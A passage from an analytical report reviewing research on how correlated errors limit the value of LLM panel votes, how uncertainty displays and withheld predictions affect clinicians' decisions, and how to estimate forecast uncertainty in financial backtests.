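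### Errors that no vote can reveal

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, builds shared mistakes into a model that predicts when a panel deserves trust. Each question has a difficulty, which sets the probability that any one member answers it correctly. Across questions this probability follows a beta distribution. Its mean $a$ is the members' average accuracy, and its spread produces the correlation $\rho$ between their errors. A member that errs gives one particular wrong answer, the same for the whole panel, with probability $s$, and otherwise a wrong answer of its own. All $M$ members then agree on the shared wrong answer with probability

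$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

The product is the probability that all the members are wrong, and $s^M$ is the probability that they then all give the same wrong answer. Liu calls the result the shared-error floor. The vote is unanimous in these cases, so no rule based on agreement can catch the errors.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so $s=1$. The table applies Liu's model to the five members who are each right 80% of the time.

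| Vote | Independent errors: share of questions | Majority right | Correlation of 0.5: share of questions | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 33% | 99.9% | 67% | 91% |
| 4–1 | 42% | 98.5% | 18% | 69% |
| 3–2 | 26% | 80% | 14% | 56% |
| All questions | 100% | 94% | 100% | 82% |

When the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the majority of five is hardly more accurate than one member, and unanimous votes are twice as common as with independent errors. The vote share changes from underconfident to overconfident. All five members give the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions, up from 0.03%, and checking for disagreement cannot catch these errors. If a question has several possible wrong answers and only half the errors land on the same one, the rate falls to 0.2%.

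Liu tested the model on four language models from different companies and seven public question sets. It predicted the panel's accuracy from the measured accuracy, correlation and pattern of wrong answers, with an average error of 2.8 points. Three of the sets show how much the value of a unanimous answer can vary.

| Question set | Panel accuracy | Unanimous votes | Right when unanimous | Unanimous and wrong |
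|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 95.6% | 85% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 36.9% | 13% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| Broad knowledge, up to ten options (MMLU-Pro) | 45.8% | 48% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

In mathematics, a system that answered only when all four models agreed would have answered 85% of the problems and made two mistakes in about 425 answers. Wrong answers to such problems vary, because there are many ways to get a number wrong. In science, answers were roughly twice as likely to be right when all the models agreed, but almost one in four of those answers was still wrong. Liu traced those errors to conventions that every model applied, such as giving a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit.

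Voting among different models also worked better than voting among repeated answers from one model. On 30 hard competition problems, a vote among the four models was right 70% of the time, while a vote among 32 answers from a single model was right 43% of the time. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 across repeated answers and 0.47 across models from different families. In a coding test, programs passed 95% of held-out checks when the panel agreed unanimously and 53% when it split. Liu concedes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal, but argues that it is valuable because it shows which answers to trust.

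### Votes against the best member

A vote, or any other rule that selects one of the members' answers, fails whenever every member is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. On 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500 (5.2%), every model was wrong, so no selection rule could be right on more than 94.8% of the problems.

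The correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all the models are wrong together. Suppose three models each err on half the questions, and any two err together on a quarter of them. All three might be right on a quarter of the questions, with exactly two wrong on each of the rest. They would never all fail, but the majority would be wrong 75% of the time. The same pairwise figures fit a panel in which all three err on a quarter of the questions and exactly one errs on each of the rest, which makes the majority right 75% of the time. Chen estimated the all-wrong rate of the 67 models from their pairwise correlations and got about 2%, less than half the observed rate. This method was accurate for two models and got worse as the pool grew.

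Actual votes fell well short of the ceiling. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. The majority vote was 10 points worse on average on MMLU-Pro and 2 points worse on an easier mix of questions, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. When the members were about equally accurate, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

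Chen's and Liu's figures don't fit together well, so there is reason to treat their absolute levels with caution. Liu's four models solved more of MATH-500 than Chen's ceiling allows for 67 models. Chen used only part of the set, but stricter automatic grading probably also rejected some correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, Chen measured 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a member of Liu's panel that scored 46%. Liu's high floor on that set may therefore reflect how the models were run more than what the best ones can do.

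Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral toward another. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The panel matched it on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 94%. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for the effective number of members, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and wrong on fewer than one.

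The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them, which is far above their overall accuracy but far below the near-certainty that nine independent votes would justify. Weighting the judges by accuracy, even with access to the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Some of the gap may come from the items. Kohli drew a third of them from those on which people disagreed most, and when an item has no clear answer, the judges can appear to share an error.

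Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a larger loss from voting. On 305 four-option questions, the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. Models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if all 15 had guessed at random, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time. The paper's conclusion that the panel collectively holds the answers but voting can't extract them is therefore too generous.

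### Panels on medical questions

In the largest medical comparison, a majority vote also did no better than the best single model. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 12 models on 3,076 questions from medical exams, clinical cases and research abstracts. The majority was right on 88.0% and the best single model on 88.3%, a difference chance could easily explain. Even the best of all possible committees, chosen after the results were known, reached only 89.4%. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, the most common of 25 answers from five models scored 84.2% and the best model 84.0%. *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026) reports 78.9% for the best combination of small open models and 77.7% for the best one alone.

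These comparisons favor the single model in one respect, because researchers identified the best member from the same questions on which they tested the vote, whereas a hospital has to choose a model in advance. The 12 models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested averaged about 82%, so voting scored six points higher than a randomly chosen member would on average. Voting also cost ten times as much as using the best model.

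Voting did better on two tasks that are closer to clinical work. *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications* tested how well models graded the severity of complications from real discharge letters after liver surgery. A vote among open models graded 78.6% of cases correctly, more than any single model, and adding two proprietary models raised this to 79.4%. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, five models each proposed diagnoses for written cases without answer options. The first five entries of the combined list included the right diagnosis more often than those of any single model's list, but its first entry was only about as accurate as the best model's.

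When models agreed on an answer, it was usually right, but not always. *Comparative performance of contemporary multimodal large language models in retinal imaging* tested six models on 226 questions. At least four models agreed on 182 of them, and their answer was right on 89.6% of those. On another 31, fewer than four models gave the most common answer, which was right 61% of the time. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* tested models on 169 questions. The median share of models behind the majority answer was 0.88 when that answer was right and 0.56 when it was wrong. This gives an AUROC of about 0.91 for telling right answers from wrong ones, but that estimate is based on only 16 wrong answers. When the researchers gave every model the same retrieved evidence, the median share behind right answers rose to 0.97, but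 the number of wrong answers also rose, from 16 to 20.

Some apparent shared errors are faults in the test. The 12 models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested all missed the same 107 questions, and at least eight models chose the same answer on 94 of these. A newer model classified the official answer as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. But the newer model may make the same mistakes as the other 12, and no clinician reviewed the disputed questions.

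The evidence here that is closest to finance concerns sentiment analysis, the classification of texts as positive or negative, which investors apply to news. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Lefort and colleagues in which ensembles improved results on this task only marginally, as one would expect from members that aren't independent.

### Agreement after discussion

Some medical systems let the members of a panel discuss a case before they vote. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects the confidence score. Three copies of a model, each acting as a different specialist, answered a question separately. Each then read a summary of all three analyses and voted again. The researchers tested three models this way on 1,272 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 2,000 Vietnamese medical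 questions.

The table gives the results for one of the models, Qwen3-32B, on the US questions.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 81.2% | 96.8% |
| Right when unanimous | 89.9% | 84.5% |
| AUROC of agreement for detecting errors | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Error rate when the system answers 80% of questions | 10.2% | 15.5% |

The error rate without referral was 16.7%, so referring a fifth of the questions by the final vote barely reduced it. Accuracy hardly changed, from 84.1% for the first majority to 83.3% for the final answer. Across all the models and both sets of questions, the AUROC fell from 0.62–0.69 to 0.54–0.57.

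The cause was conformity. When the vote was 2–1 and the dissenter was right, the dissenter switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases, only a little less often than dissenters who were wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues simulated a panel in which only mistaken dissenters switched, it became unanimous about as often, but agreement kept nearly all its value as a warning. The damage therefore came from members switching whether or not they were right. The same damage occurred on the Vietnamese questions in a panel of three different models. The remedy is to record the first votes and use them to decide which cases to refer.

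Five separate answers from one model did better than the three specialists. On the US questions, their agreement had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.78, and for every model their majority answer was at least as accurate as the result of the discussion. Testoni and Calixto (2026) likewise found in *Mind the Gap* that consistency across ten answers was the best overall confidence score for ten open models on clinical questions. The score's reliability varied by specialty and question type, so a referral cutoff chosen on a mixed exam could be too lax in one department and too strict in another.

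A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) analyzed runs of 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On GPQA, the most common answer was wrong in 42% to 60% of runs, depending on the version of the test. If every question had been equally hard, this would have happened in less than 1% of runs in most versions. On many questions, the model consistently tended toward a particular wrong option, and asking again mostly repeated it. Agreement among the answers separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85.

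### What multiple-choice tests leave out

A multiple-choice question shows the model the right answer among a few others. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from 2,576 of their questions, the models' average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of this drop occurred because some questions, such as which statement about a tooth is true, can't be answered without the options. Chen found a similar effect in a smaller test on GPQA. With options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed on 10 of 79 questions, as judged by a panel of five language models. Options therefore hide questions that no model knows how to answer, because in a large panel at least one model is likely to guess correctly.

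Exams also supply the relevant facts and guarantee one best answer. Clinicians have to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and sometimes recognize that they don't have enough information. Familiarity with the questions may help the models too. Given only the answer options, the strongest models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions, and the 12 models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. This doesn't prove memorization, since easy questions may be easier to reconstruct, but agreement on published exams may be a poor guide to agreement on new patients.

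The most serious omission for the decisions in this report is probability. Suppose five models each estimate a borrower's risk of default at 10%. If a lender asks whether the borrower will default, all five answer no, and the vote share is 100%. If the estimates are correct, one such borrower in ten will default, and a lender who reads the vote as certainty will charge too little interest. Likewise, five models that each estimate a 15% chance of illness will vote unanimously for "healthy", although a doctor with a 10% treatment threshold should treat. Developers could instead have the panel state probabilities, average them, and recalibrate the result on cases with known outcomes.

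## Experiments with clinicians

A calibrated probability helps a patient only if the clinician who sees it makes a better decision. Tests on stored data can't show whether this happens, because they leave clinicians out or assume how they will behave. In experiments, researchers give clinicians patient cases with a model's advice, some of it wrong, and compare the decisions they make under different displays. A system can show its uncertainty next to the prediction, or it can withhold unreliable predictions and leave those cases to the clinician. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained of tools that do neither: "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

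### Following wrong advice

Clinicians often accept a model's advice when it is wrong, a tendency researchers call overreliance or automation bias. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when the model was systematically biased, and explanations did not prevent the loss. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, participants diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software suggested the right answer and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one.

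Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. Those who received advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

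In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. But the physicians' trust depended heavily on whether the advice came with a supporting citation. Physicians who had first answered wrongly adopted correct advice 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without one. Physicians resisted wrong advice 35% of the time with a citation and 92% without one. The citation worked like a statement of high confidence, making physicians more likely to follow both correct and wrong advice.

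Clinicians also ignore good advice. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found overreliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies, and distrust or dismissed alerts in others. Across many fields, the meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. A useful display of uncertainty therefore has to increase clinicians' doubt about wrong predictions more than about right ones.

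### Withholding unreliable predictions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of referral, reported in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. They recruited 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients in nine US states, mostly physicians, with some physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each saw nine of 45 cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The clinicians rated the likelihood of three common causes, pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and chose treatments. A patient can have any combination of the three.

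The model was a small ensemble that averaged the predictions of a neural network trained to read chest X-rays and a second model that used health records. It made 135 predictions, three per patient, and 75% were right. The researchers picked 28 predictions by hand, knowing the correct diagnoses, and only 10% of these were right on average. Of the other 107, 91% were right.

Every clinician judged the first three cases without AI. For the next six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions and the other 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the 28 bad predictions. Those 134 first had to answer a question correctly to show they understood that the message implied nothing about the diagnosis.

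The table covers only the 28 predictions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the result without AI.

| | No AI | Bad prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses judged correctly | 66% | 56%* | 64% |
| Conditions present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43%* | 21% |
| Treatment decisions correct | 64% | 53%* | 58% |

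Bad predictions lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. Withholding the predictions removed those false diagnoses and brought accuracy nearly back to its starting level. But missed diagnoses stayed high, though their rise from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by about a third over the level without AI, which was a statistically significant increase.

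Whether withholding the prediction helped therefore depends on how harmful a missed diagnosis is compared with a false one. About half of the conditions in question were present. If the two errors are equally harmful, 100 such judgments produce about 33 units of harm without AI, 44 with the bad prediction and 34 with the prediction withheld. If a miss is nine times as harmful, as in the earlier examples, the totals are 189 without AI, 220 with the bad prediction and 218 with it withheld. Withholding is then almost no better than showing a prediction that is nearly always wrong. Because the missed-diagnosis rates are uncertain, these totals show how much the result depends on the relative harm of the two errors, but not which policy is better.

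The comparison with no AI is also weak because the cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the difference. Only the two groups that saw AI were randomly assigned, and the researchers did not directly test the difference between them (56% against 64%). Bad predictions lowered accuracy more among physician assistants and nurse practitioners (from 72% to 51%) than among physicians (from 65% to 59%), but the study was too small to test that contrast.

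On the 107 good predictions, clinicians were right 80% of the time without AI and 85% to 86% with it. Across good and bad predictions, weighted by the number of each, their accuracy was about 77% without AI, 79% when they saw every prediction and 81% when the bad ones were withheld. Even a filter built from the correct answers therefore raised accuracy only about two points above showing every prediction.

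A real filter would do worse, because an uncertainty estimate also withholds many good predictions. By these figures, withholding a bad prediction raises accuracy by 8 points, from 56% to 64%. Withholding a good one lowers it by about 5 points, if clinicians then do as well as they did without AI. Withholding therefore raises accuracy overall only if more than 38% of the withheld predictions are wrong. The skin-lesion ensemble was wrong on only 27% of the images it set aside, the most uncertain fifth. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but a filter with an excellent risk-coverage curve could still lower clinicians' accuracy.

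### What simulations assume

Earlier support for withholding predictions came partly from simulations, in which researchers collected clinicians' unaided decisions and a model's predictions on the same cases. They then calculated how the team would have done if the clinician had followed the model on some cases and decided alone on the rest. This calculation assumes that clinicians who learn that a model has withheld its prediction decide just as they would without a model.

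Jabbour and colleagues' results contradict the assumption that clinicians decide the same way when a model withholds its prediction as they do without AI. A simulation based on that assumption would have predicted the same rate of missed treatments as without AI, but the actual rate was about a third higher. More records of unaided decisions can't correct this error, because they don't show how clinicians react to a withheld prediction. The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the change. Clinicians may have read the deferral message as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the instructions. The diagnoses still on the screen may have come to mind more easily than the hidden ones. Or the message may have made the case seem harder and prompted slower reasoning, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate cases as slightly harder when the model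 deferred, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI.

In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (*Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, 2026), Brown, Wrenn and colleagues ran a simulation with emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. Boosted trees predicted which arriving patients would die or need intensive care, and which patients leaving the department would return within 30 days. A second model flagged predictions that were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain. The uncertainty estimate came from a virtual ensemble, a shortcut that uses parts of one boosted model as the ensemble's members.

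No clinician took part. The researchers took clinicians' decisions from the records and assumed that clinicians would change a decision only if the model predicted a worse outcome. When it did, they assumed clinicians would always change the decision for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had several chronic illnesses or had a severe complaint, and would change it 20% of the time for everyone else. The table gives the AUROC for each arrangement.

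| Task and hospital | Clinicians alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Best result with some withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Arrival, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Withholding some of the model's advice beat showing all of it only on the discharge task, where the clinicians were better than the model. On that task a hospital could have left the model out, which would have been slightly better in Boston and slightly worse at Vanderbilt. Where the model was better than the clinicians, withholding removed advice they needed.

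Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how users interpret a missing prediction. Measuring that behavior instead of assuming it might still not reveal the problem if performance were judged by AUROC. For a yes-or-no decision, AUROC is the average of the share of ill patients caught and the share of healthy patients cleared. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, that average was 0.67 both without AI and with predictions withheld, because clinicians missed more diagnoses when predictions were withheld but also made fewer false ones, and the two effects nearly canceled.

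### Showing the uncertainty

If withholding a prediction changes clinicians' errors, a system could instead show the prediction with its uncertainty. The evidence that this helps is mixed and comes from small studies. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts saw blood cell images with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%, and only a comparison with experts who saw no score could show whether the score helped. Some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty, so in those cases the score was falsely reassuring.

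Uncertainty displays can also raise trust without improving judgment. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of a model's outlines on MRI scans. With uncertainty information, their average trust score rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and time per review fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These results don't measure whether the physicians caught more mistakes. The display may have directed their attention to the right places, or they may have checked less.

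Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a display based on a real ensemble in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. Three language models from different companies rated each recommendation, and the mean of their ratings set the color. Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group they were in. The group with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

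This is the best evidence that an ensemble's confidence can improve physicians' decisions, but the design probably makes the ensemble look better than it is. The researchers planted the errors instead of using ones that language models tend to make, and a panel should spot planted errors more easily than errors its members share. The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva also lists GPT-5.1 as one of the three raters, so one member was rating advice from its own model. Half the recommendations were wrong, so the warnings had far more errors to catch than they would with a good model in ordinary use. The physicians received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

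The colors also depended on calibration. The light was red when the panel's mean confidence fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange when it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the three models routinely overstate their confidence, the light will turn red for few wrong recommendations. Developers could instead set the cutoffs using past cases with known outcomes.

A planned trial at the University of California, San Francisco should test uncertainty displays more cleanly. *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a plan for 100 clinicians to judge eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness. Some cases will include a 95% interval around the model's probability, and others only the probability. Independently, the display will either give the model's own probability or use the model's evidence to update the clinician's initial estimate. Half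 the predictions will be deliberately misleading. In May 2026 the trial had not begun recruiting, and no results seem to have appeared since. Because the researchers will write the predictions in advance, the trial can show whether intervals help clinicians but not whether an ensemble produces useful intervals.

Conformal methods can also give clinicians a prediction set, which is a list of diagnoses instead of a single one, long enough to include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. A long list shows that the model can't narrow the case down. But a clinician who always chooses from such a list can be right at most 90% of the time, so always doing so would make a specialist who is right in 95% of cases without the list less accurate.

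*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarizes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists received a language model's advice in different formats. A list of candidate diagnoses increased the risk of following wrong suggestions, while step-by-step reasoning gave the best accuracy. This gives some reason for caution about prediction sets, although the lists had no conformal guarantee, so true prediction sets might do better. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* uses conformal prediction to mark where a model's outline on a medical image is uncertain. The method reduced false positives for all three structures studied, but nobody has validated it in clinical practice.

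### Combining signals by eye

A clinician who receives a prediction must combine it with other evidence, and people make predictable errors in doing so. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) studied 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. The physicians read six short descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. They estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative signal, and estimated again. The signal came from a dipstick urine test for some physicians and from an AI tool for the others. Both signals detected 80% of infections and were negative for 60% of patients without one.

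Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 41% less after an AI signal. About a third of the AI group barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of the dipstick group. In their comments, the physicians in the AI group who did so often said they distrusted the tool or did not know how it worked. None mentioned legal liability, possibly because malpractice suits are rare under Danish law.

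The physicians also treated positive and negative AI signals as equally informative. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of infection by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the signal is among infected patients than among others. The ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2 for a positive signal and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for a negative one, so a negative signal should change the estimate more. Huang and colleagues estimated how much weight physicians gave each signal, where 1 is correct. The weights were 1.07 for positive dipsticks and 1.12 for negative ones, but 0.87 for positive AI signals and 0.55 for negative ones. For a patient with an initial 50% probability of infection, these weights imply the following estimates.

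| Signal | Correct estimate | Physicians with dipstick | Physicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The error affected treatment, as physicians in the AI group were 15 percentage points less likely than those in the dipstick group to withdraw an antibiotic prescription after a negative signal. The physicians had the accuracy figures for both signals, so having those figures was not enough to prevent the error. Huang and colleagues suggest that medical training teaches doctors a rule for reading a dipstick, but no such rule exists for a new tool.

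Next, the physicians saw three more patients with both signals, which always agreed. One group learned that the AI tool had not used the dipstick result, while the other was told on every screen that it had. In the second group, the dipstick added little or nothing to the AI signal, so those physicians should have changed their estimates by about 7 points less than the first group. Instead, the two groups changed theirs by nearly the same amount, a mistake called correlation neglect. The data rule out a difference of more than about 3 points.

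If a patient's risk is 20%, a positive AI signal raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. A positive dipstick in this part of the experiment had a likelihood ratio of 1.4. The AI signal already included the dipstick result, so a physician who also multiplies the odds by 1.4 counts it twice and gets 41%. In similar cases, prescriptions almost doubled when a redundant positive dipstick accompanied a positive AI signal. The design couldn't detect the opposite effect, because few of these low-risk patients received antibiotics to begin with.

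Confusion about the second signal doesn't seem to explain the result, which also held among physicians who had used the AI signal earlier and among those who didn't believe they could read the dipstick better than the tool could. But the cases were hypothetical, and physicians had no chance to learn from outcomes. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence that radiologists reject AI information less often as they gain experience with it.

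When people look at several models' outputs, agreement will seem like stronger evidence than it is. The physicians in Huang and colleagues' study knew that one signal contained the other and still counted both. A doctor who sees three networks trained on the same scans, or a loan officer who sees a credit score beside a default model that already uses it, usually isn't told about the overlap. They may also discount each model because it is a machine, which is an error in the opposite direction but won't necessarily cancel the first.

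It is safer for the system to combine the outputs first, with weights fitted to past outcomes, and show the user one recalibrated probability. Huang and colleagues propose either a single combined signal or a tool that supplies only information the physician doesn't already have. Both options conflict with the physicians' preferences, since more than three-quarters considered it important to see the dipstick result separately. A single number also hides disagreement between the combined models, but the system could still recommend a further test when that disagreement makes one worthwhile, without showing each model's output.

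### Averaging the physician and the model

A combined model can include the clinician's own estimate as one of its members. Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, tried this at Stanford with a random forest of 1,000 trees. Whenever one of three hematologists ordered a genetic test for blood cancer mutations, the forest used the patient's live health record to predict whether the test would find a harmful mutation. The hematologists emailed their estimates before the result arrived.

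The forest and the ordering physicians ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78, but their probabilities differed much more. The physicians often put the chance of a mutation above 90%, and their Brier score was 0.36, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Averaging the physician's estimate with a second hematologist's gave 0.26, and averaging it with the forest's gave 0.21. The intervals for the physician alone (0.25 to 0.50) and with the forest (0.09 to 0.35) overlap widely, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Because the physicians were so overconfident, recalibrating their estimates without averaging might have achieved part of the gain.

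Simply showing the forest's estimate did much less. When the forest's and the ordering physician's estimates fell on opposite sides of 50%, the researchers asked other hematologists for an estimate before and after seeing the forest's. The hematologists changed their estimates in 20% of these cases, and never enough to cross 50%. The sample is tiny, because the researchers planned for 100 tests and the forest and the ordering physician agreed on more than 70%. That leaves fewer than 30 disagreements and about six changed estimates at most. The hematologists were also sometimes right not to change their estimates, because the forest didn't have access to outside records, which in some cases contained earlier mutation results. Averaging would have pulled a well-informed physician's estimate toward a prediction made without those records.

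This study came closest to ordinary care, but the physicians had already ordered the tests, so their estimates did not affect treatment. None of these experiments measured whether patients did better. Few used ensembles, and only Qazi and colleagues' physicians saw a confidence rating that several models had produced together. Brown and colleagues propose a trial that would fill part of the gap by comparing clinicians who see every prediction, clinicians for whom the system withholds some, and clinicians without AI.

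## Backtests of investment and lending models

Past prices show what almost any investment rule would have earned, as long as its trades were too small to move the market. Researchers can therefore measure the value of an uncertainty estimate in money. Studies of clinicians can't do the same, because they can't show what would have happened to a patient under the treatment the doctor didn't choose. But researchers choose the rules for a backtest knowing how the past turned out, and even a long history contains few independent months.

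### How a backtest works and what distorts it

Liao, Neuhierl and colleagues (2025), in *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing*, ran a typical backtest. They trained a neural network on US stock data from 1955 to 1972 and used the data from 1973 to 1982 to choose its settings. The network then used 123 characteristics of each stock, such as past returns and accounting figures, to forecast that stock's return for every month of 1983. The researchers built portfolios from the forecasts and recorded what the portfolios would have earned. They repeated the procedure one year at a time, retraining the network each year, through the end of 2021.

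The usual summary of a backtest is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. Doubling every position doubles both the excess return and the volatility, so the ratio stays the same.

A backtest overstates a strategy's performance if it uses information that investors didn't have at the time. Companies publish their accounts months after the period they cover, so Liao and colleagues use annual figures only after six months and quarterly figures after four. Databases tend to add successful firms late and fill in their earlier returns. To limit this bias, the researchers discard each firm's first 24 months. Another common problem is survivorship bias, which occurs when a backtest starts from a list of companies that exist today and so leaves out those that failed.

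Trading costs can also eliminate the profit shown in a backtest. Forecasting models often seem to perform best on rarely traded shares of small companies, which a fund can't buy in quantity at the recorded price.

Repeated testing is harder to correct for. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years of data. Over ten years it is about 0.32, so a researcher who tries 100 independent, worthless strategies should expect the best of them to show a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had already found their predictors successful over much of this period. They advise readers to compare the strategies with each other rather than rely on the absolute returns.

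### The margin of error in a return forecast

A fund that wants to trade less when its forecasts are uncertain has to estimate that uncertainty. The obvious estimate is much too low because it treats stocks as independent, when they tend to rise and fall together.

Suppose the monthly returns of 500 stocks each contain a common shock with a standard deviation of 4% and a separate shock with a standard deviation of 8%. A model learns the stocks' average expected return from 240 months of data, or 120,000 observations. If the observations were independent, the standard error would be 0.026 percentage points. But averaging over the stocks cancels only the separate shocks, and the data contain only 240 draws of the common shock, so the true standard error is about 0.26 points, ten times as large. The formula for the effective number of members gives the same answer, since with a correlation of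 0.2, 500 stocks are equivalent to about five independent ones.

Liao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The main error in a forecast comes from the common shocks that happened to occur during the training years. This error shrinks with more months of training data, but adding more stocks doesn't remove it.

They offer two methods for measuring this error. One is a form of bootstrap, which creates many alternative histories and retrains the network on each one:

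1. Subtract the network's forecasts from the actual returns, which leaves a forecast error for every stock in every month.
2. Draw one random number for each month and multiply all the stocks' errors in that month by it.
3. Add the new errors to the forecasts to get a simulated history, and retrain the network on it.
4. Repeat this many times and measure how far the retrained networks' forecasts differ from the original one.

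Using the same random number for every stock in a month keeps their errors moving together. If each stock had its own number, the common shock would become positive for some stocks and negative for others, so it would largely cancel out. The simulated histories would then contain almost no market-wide random variation, and the retrained networks' predictions would be too similar. In simulations with 500 stocks and 240 months, Liao and colleagues found that the estimated margins were about right with one number per month but far too narrow with a separate number for each stock.

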